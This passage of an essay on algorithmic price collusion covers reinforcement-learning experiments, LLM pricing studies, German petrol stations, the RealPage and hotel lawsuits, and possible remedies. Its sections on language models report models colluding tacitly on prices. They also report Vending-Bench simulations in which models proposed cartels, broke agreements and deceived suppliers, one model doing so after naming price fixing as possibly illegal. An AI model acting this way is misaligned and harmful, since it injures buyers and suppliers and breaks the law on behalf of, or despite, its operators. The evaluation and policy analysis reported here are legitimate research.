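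Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenged that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and confirmed that a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But when they forced one algorithm to *raise* its price, the other responded with the same kind of price war in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same pattern from all 225 states. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing and interpreted it as a sign that the algorithms could restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso thought it showed only that there was no other pattern for prices to settle into.

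They then calculated the most profitable plan against each trained algorithm, allowing price cuts to last longer than one period. These plans increased profit by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five pairs of algorithms that they trained until behaviour was stable, as in the original study. They suggest that the earlier figure was only 0.2% because Calvano and colleagues tested only a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy.

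The price war does make a brief discount unprofitable, but it would not deter a rival that planned further ahead. Buyers still pay the high prices as long as no such rival appears. Ezrachi and Stucke's argument about fast punishment suggests that these prices would survive a well-informed competitor, and the finding mainly weakens that idea.

### The choice of algorithm

Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price the seller charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also tried an algorithm that updates its estimates for the other prices, using what the seller would have earned by charging them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, this brought prices down to the competitive level among algorithms that ignored future profits.

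In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and his co-authors replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of exploration. Their own algorithms tried prices at random. The algorithms used by Asker and his co-authors explored mechanically, starting with estimates that were too high and switching to another price whenever one earned less than estimated. Calvano and his co-authors accepted that mechanical exploration could produce high prices by mistake, but maintained that algorithms that explore at random learn to collude.

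The reply defends the original experiment, but it doesn't show that other designs would collude. Whoever chooses the learning method may thus determine whether prices rise without setting any prices. The digital eye scenario is still possible if, as the agencies assume, people write the algorithm.

### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when neither seller punishes the other. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this in a 2025 paper, *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats*. In their model, one seller picks its prices at random with fixed odds and never reacts to its rival. The other uses software that learns the most profitable response.

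Suppose, as a simplified example, that a product costs nothing to supply, the buyer will pay up to €10, and the cheaper seller always gets the sale. Competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose the first seller charges €10 half the time and €4 the other half. The second seller can charge €3.99 and earn that amount every time, or charge €9.99 and make the sale only half the time, earning about €5 on average. Its software therefore learns to charge €9.99. The first seller earns €2 on average, all from its days at €4, and the buyer pays about €7 on average. If the first seller instead charged €9.98 every day, the second seller's software would learn to undercut it.

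Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the result but objects to the original paper's title. He argues that collusion requires at least two complicit sellers, whereas here the second only responds as well as it can to the prices it faces. He calls the outcome non-competitive instead. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) acknowledges the distinction but uses "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level that algorithms produce.

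Hartline's usage is closer to the law, because it would be odd to accuse a seller of colluding when it has only undercut its rival. But the buyer in the example pays €7 whether or not the pricing is called collusion. Hartline says that regulators would need to act against the first seller to ensure competitive prices, and might struggle to tell whether it was manipulating the market or just pricing badly. The result also means that agencies cannot dismiss the concern about algorithms merely by showing that the algorithms do not punish price cuts.

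### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are already trained when a seller starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each copy received prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the two could communicate only through prices.

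Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. The first told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to a monopolist's under the first version and averaged 28.6, a profit gain of about 55%, under the second.

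If prices change hourly, 300 periods take less than two weeks, which largely answers the objection about training time. The experiment is also closer to the digital eye than the Q-learning studies were. A shopkeeper could give such instructions in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, for a product that cost 1. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Avoiding price wars therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but price cuts did little to provoke one. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, a model typically responded to a rival's 10-cent cut by cutting its own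 price by only about 1 cent in the next period, though some of the effect lasted longer.

The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led GPT-4 to earn close to monopoly profits. Average profit was 27.19, a gain of 43%.

Real competitors may use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested small, cheap models from four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Anthropic's Claude, 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT had no gain, only because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, so profit gain is a poor measure of harm to buyers in such cases.

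Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to lead price increases, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. An authority looking for the most profitable firm could therefore easily miss the one that had raised the price.

Forbidding the software to collude, as the firm in the digital eye scenario does, may not help either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language models chose how much to sell. A written ban did not reduce collusion between the models, but enforcement from outside did.

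### Models that run simulated businesses

Language models can also collude by explicit agreement if they can write to each other. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

In a 2026 test, three competing AI models could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus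 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs.

This is express collusion rather than the "digital eye" scenario. Ohlhausen's comparison with Morse code fits it well, and the emails would give an enforcer evidence. But in her example executives made the agreement, whereas here the proposal came from the models, a possibility the agencies had set aside in 2017.

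The behaviour varies a good deal between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in the vending test, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In September 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded, though all three deceived their suppliers.

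## Evidence from German petrol stations and from the courts

The sellers in these experiments were simulated, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany suited the study because its transparency rules already required stations to report every price change. However, no public record showed which stations used the software.

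### Finding the stations that used software

The researchers inferred this from how each station behaved. Two of the four, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team tracked how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals' changes, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other.

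For example, a station would count as using pricing software if, in June 2017, it went from five price changes a day to nine and also began to respond to rivals within minutes, but not if it only changed its prices more often. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available. This timing is good evidence that the method detects software, though a more attentive new manager could produce the same pattern.

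The researchers also had to account for stations choosing whether to adopt the software. If a station buys it because a price war has just ended, its margins will rise whatever the software does. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for support from the brand's headquarters, which outsiders could not see. Headquarters have helped stations pay for new technology before, such as electronic payment, and may have done so again. A station whose brand has adopted widely is thus more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local market.

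This removes much of the problem, but it assumes that headquarters changed nothing else at the same time. If a brand introduced the software and also told its managers not to start price wars, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that instruction.

### What happened to margins

Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without a local rival gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper reported smaller effects, and its small-market results covered only markets with two stations.

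| | 2020 working paper | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of adoption | 9%, only where there are rivals | About 15% |
| No local rival | No increase | No increase |
| Only some local stations adopt | No change (two stations) | No increase (two or three stations) |
| All local stations adopt | 28% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

These are percentages of the margin, not the price. The two stations in the earlier example earn 10 cents a litre at a price of €1.10, so a 40% rise in their margin would be 4 cents a litre, less than 4% of the price.

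Which stations gained matters more than how much they gained. Margins did not rise at stations with no rivals, or at stations whose rival still set prices by hand. Both should have gained if the software raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, or by charging inattentive drivers more, as the chief executive of a2i Systems described. The Bol.com study found a similar pattern among small groups of sellers.

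Once all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This result follows partly from the method, which identifies adopters by how quickly they respond. However, the stations became no more likely to follow a rival's price increase, and the method does not explain that difference. This pattern fits Ezrachi and Stucke's argument that fast matching makes discounts pointless, but it does not support their other argument about speed, that software makes it cheaper to lead prices upwards.

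### Learning, programming or a shared vendor

In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A fixed rule to match every price cut should have raised margins sooner, so the delay suggests learning, though not necessarily by the software. Managers might have needed a year to trust it and stop overriding it, or the vendor might have improved it.

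The basic Q-learning used in the experiments would have needed far more than a year to learn to collude, so if the software did learn to collude, it used another method. The vendors say their software trains on past data before it sets any prices and that most clients let it run without human intervention, but they publish little else about how it works.

The researchers also could not see which software each station used. Two stations with the same vendor might be in a hub and spoke arrangement, while two with different vendors would be closer to the predictable agent or the digital eye. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, so competing stations could well have shared a vendor. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any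 company they mention.

Higher margins also need not mean collusion in the economist's sense. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, documented that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model, such simple algorithms can raise prices even though every firm is competing and none punishes another for past discounts. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it knows its rival's software will respond to any cut.

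The German study is nevertheless the best evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside a laboratory, at least in small markets like Ohlhausen's desert town. It would do little to help a plaintiff under Section 1, because it contains no evidence of an agreement.

### RealPage and Yardi

The US cases have instead involved competitors that buy pricing from the same vendor. The largest cases involve RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, and the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024.

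The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential data, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and that RealPage used this data to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that RealPage's software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users. RealPage denies coordinating rents. According to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the company says its customers are always free to reject a recommendation.

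None of this requires a self-learning algorithm. The conduct is very close to what Ohlhausen said Bob may not do, and the government brought the case under the Sherman Act of 1890.

In the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed that its software would generally recommend rents using only the landlord's own data and public information. The company may still train its models on other landlords' confidential data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must also apply to price increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

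A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported, and North Carolina's own case continued. In October a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The District of Columbia is still suing, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). As with the airlines in 1994, the settlements came before any trial had answered the central question.

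The rulings issued before the settlements conflict with each other. The Tennessee judge refused to treat the alleged scheme as illegal *per se*, because courts had too little experience with pricing algorithms, so the renters would have had to prove harm to competition. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a case about similar rental software, a judge in Washington State expressly disagreed. According to Wilson Sonsini's summary, that ruling held that new technology does not take price fixing out of the *per se* rule, which is Ohlhausen's point about Morse code. The Tennessee ruling is harder to reconcile with her speech, because there the algorithm did make a legal difference, in the defendants' favour.

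### The hotel cases

Two appeals courts have considered the same hotel software, sold by Cendyn, and reached opposite results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The court found it insufficient that the hotels had knowingly bought the same service and that prices had then risen. According to FindLaw's text of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the judges thought that hotels would "undoubtedly violate Section 1" if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But the plaintiffs had dropped that claim on appeal, and they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

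In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels continuously fed confidential room prices and occupancy figures to pricing software and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. That is odd for casinos, which have a strong reason to fill their rooms because they make money from guests once they are inside.

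The hotels argued that they could override any recommendation. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* reports that the court rejected this defence because an agreement on prices is price fixing even if competitors don't always stick to it. This weakens the 2024 advice of Ohlhausen and her colleagues, who preferred rulings that required more than a recommendation users could ignore. The court also did not expect the plaintiffs to explain how the software worked before seeing any of Cendyn's documents.

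Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, write that the ruling arguably creates a split between the two courts. The courts disagree less than the results suggest, since the Atlantic City plaintiffs pursued the claim that the Las Vegas plaintiffs had abandoned. Both courts looked for an agreement among the hotels and treated the exchange of confidential data as important. If each hotel had its own self-learning algorithm that watched only public prices, neither decision would help its guests. The Third Circuit acknowledged that existing case law "may not be fully equipped to tackle future developments in technology".

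### The California and New York laws

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's law covers any industry and applies the state's antitrust statute to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

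This goes further than Ohlhausen thought necessary, but it does not cover the "digital eye" scenario, in which sellers use separate algorithms and have not conspired. The lower bar for starting a lawsuit would help renters or hotel guests who suspect an agreement but cannot yet prove it, not buyers who face high prices when no agreement exists.

New York's law is stricter than California's but covers only rented homes. It bans landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which involves collecting data such as rents from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending terms. A landlord's own program that collected rivals' advertised rents might fit that description, so New York's law comes closer to covering the digital eye scenario.

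New York's law may not survive. RealPage challenged it as a restriction on free speech, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban on following such recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that the judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech even though software produces it, and called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. The speech argument might be weaker against rules for an in-house algorithm that sets the price itself, because it makes no recommendation.

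### Can a court order software to ignore a rival?

Ohlhausen's argument that tacit collusion has no sensible remedy is weaker for software than for people. Nobody can make a station owner forget a competitor's posted price, but a programmer can remove that price from a program's data, and a monitor can check that it's gone. The RealPage settlement applies this remedy to competitors' confidential data without setting anyone's rent.

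But the settlement doesn't restrict the use of public prices, and sellers can collude tacitly with those alone. An order barring their use too might work, since Calvano and colleagues' algorithms gained little without a record of past prices. However, it would also stop sellers from matching a rival's discount, which is much of what buyers want from competition.

A more selective approach is to ban particular pricing rules. Clark and Ershov describe a suggestion by the economist Joseph Harrington, among others, that authorities examine the algorithms' rules instead of looking for communication between firms. Because an algorithm's strategy is in its code rather than in people's heads, an authority could test a program in simulated markets before anyone used it, and reject it if it punished rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high.

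Punishment is hard to tell from competition. The German stations responded to price cuts with immediate cuts of their own, as a station competing for customers also would. An authority might look for responses that go below the rival's new price, as those of Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such algorithms also started a price war when a rival *raised* its price, so an authority using this test could mistake a quirk of the algorithm for a threat to punish price cuts. A language model has no pricing rule in its code for an inspector to read, and its prices depend partly on instructions that the seller can change after the test.

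In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed auditing a seller's data instead of its code. The audit checks whether the seller passed up profit that a different price would have earned. In the earlier petrol station example, each station earns €100 a day at €1.10 but could have earned €180 at €1.09 if its rival's price had stayed the same. A competitive seller leaves no such gap, so the station fails the audit. The seller in the earlier example that chose between €10 and €4 at random would also fail, because it earned €2 on average when a steady €9.98 would have earned almost five times as much.

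The test is the most direct answer to the claim that no remedy exists, because an authority could apply it without proving intent or choosing a price. But it faces another form of Ohlhausen's objection. The station fails because it took its rival's likely response into account, and a human owner who kept his price at €1.10 for the same reason would fail too. Lawmakers would have to explain why they forbid software to do what they allow him to do. The best available reason is Ezrachi and Stucke's, that software can do this faster and in more markets.

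### Stretching the existing law

Courts could instead read the word "agreement" more broadly. Before he became a judge, Richard Posner argued that a firm which raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which they accept by following. Section 1 would then cover the owner with the ladder, and perhaps two algorithms that had learned to do the same. But Section 1 carries prison terms and triple damages, which are hard to justify against a firm that told its software not to collude. Courts would also still face the problem of what to order.

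Section 5 of the FTC Act fits better in that respect. The FTC could order a firm to change its software without proving an agreement or treating anyone as a criminal. The obstacle is again the 1984 decision, since a firm that bought self-learning software to increase its profits has an ordinary business reason for using it. The FTC's position would be stronger if the firm kept using the software after learning that it was keeping prices high by punishing discounts. The Amazon trial may show how far Section 5 reaches when a firm acts alone, but the FTC alleges that Amazon intended Project Nessie's effect, so the case won't settle what happens when nobody intended the result.

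In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested instead that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms found to have broken competition law could have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. It also raised the possibility of making the software's suppliers liable. Both ideas would make suppliers more careful, but the reversed burden of proof would apply only after an infringement, and tacit collusion isn't one.

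### The cost of deterring useful software

All these rules could discourage software that helps buyers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, made this case to the Canadian authorities and urged them to adopt the Bob test and preserve firms' incentives to innovate. Pricing software can cut a hotel's rates on a quiet night or pass on a fall in costs sooner than a person would. If a vendor could not tell in advance whether its program would pass an audit, it might sell a cruder one that responded less to all market changes, including a rival's discount.

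The German results give this objection some support. Margins did not rise at stations without rivals, or where only some of the local stations had adopted the software. A general ban would take it away from those stations too, with no sign that drivers would pay less. The results point towards rules that apply only where every seller in a small market has automated its prices. But a station cannot always know what its rivals use, and might become subject to the rules because the station across the road had bought the same kind of software.
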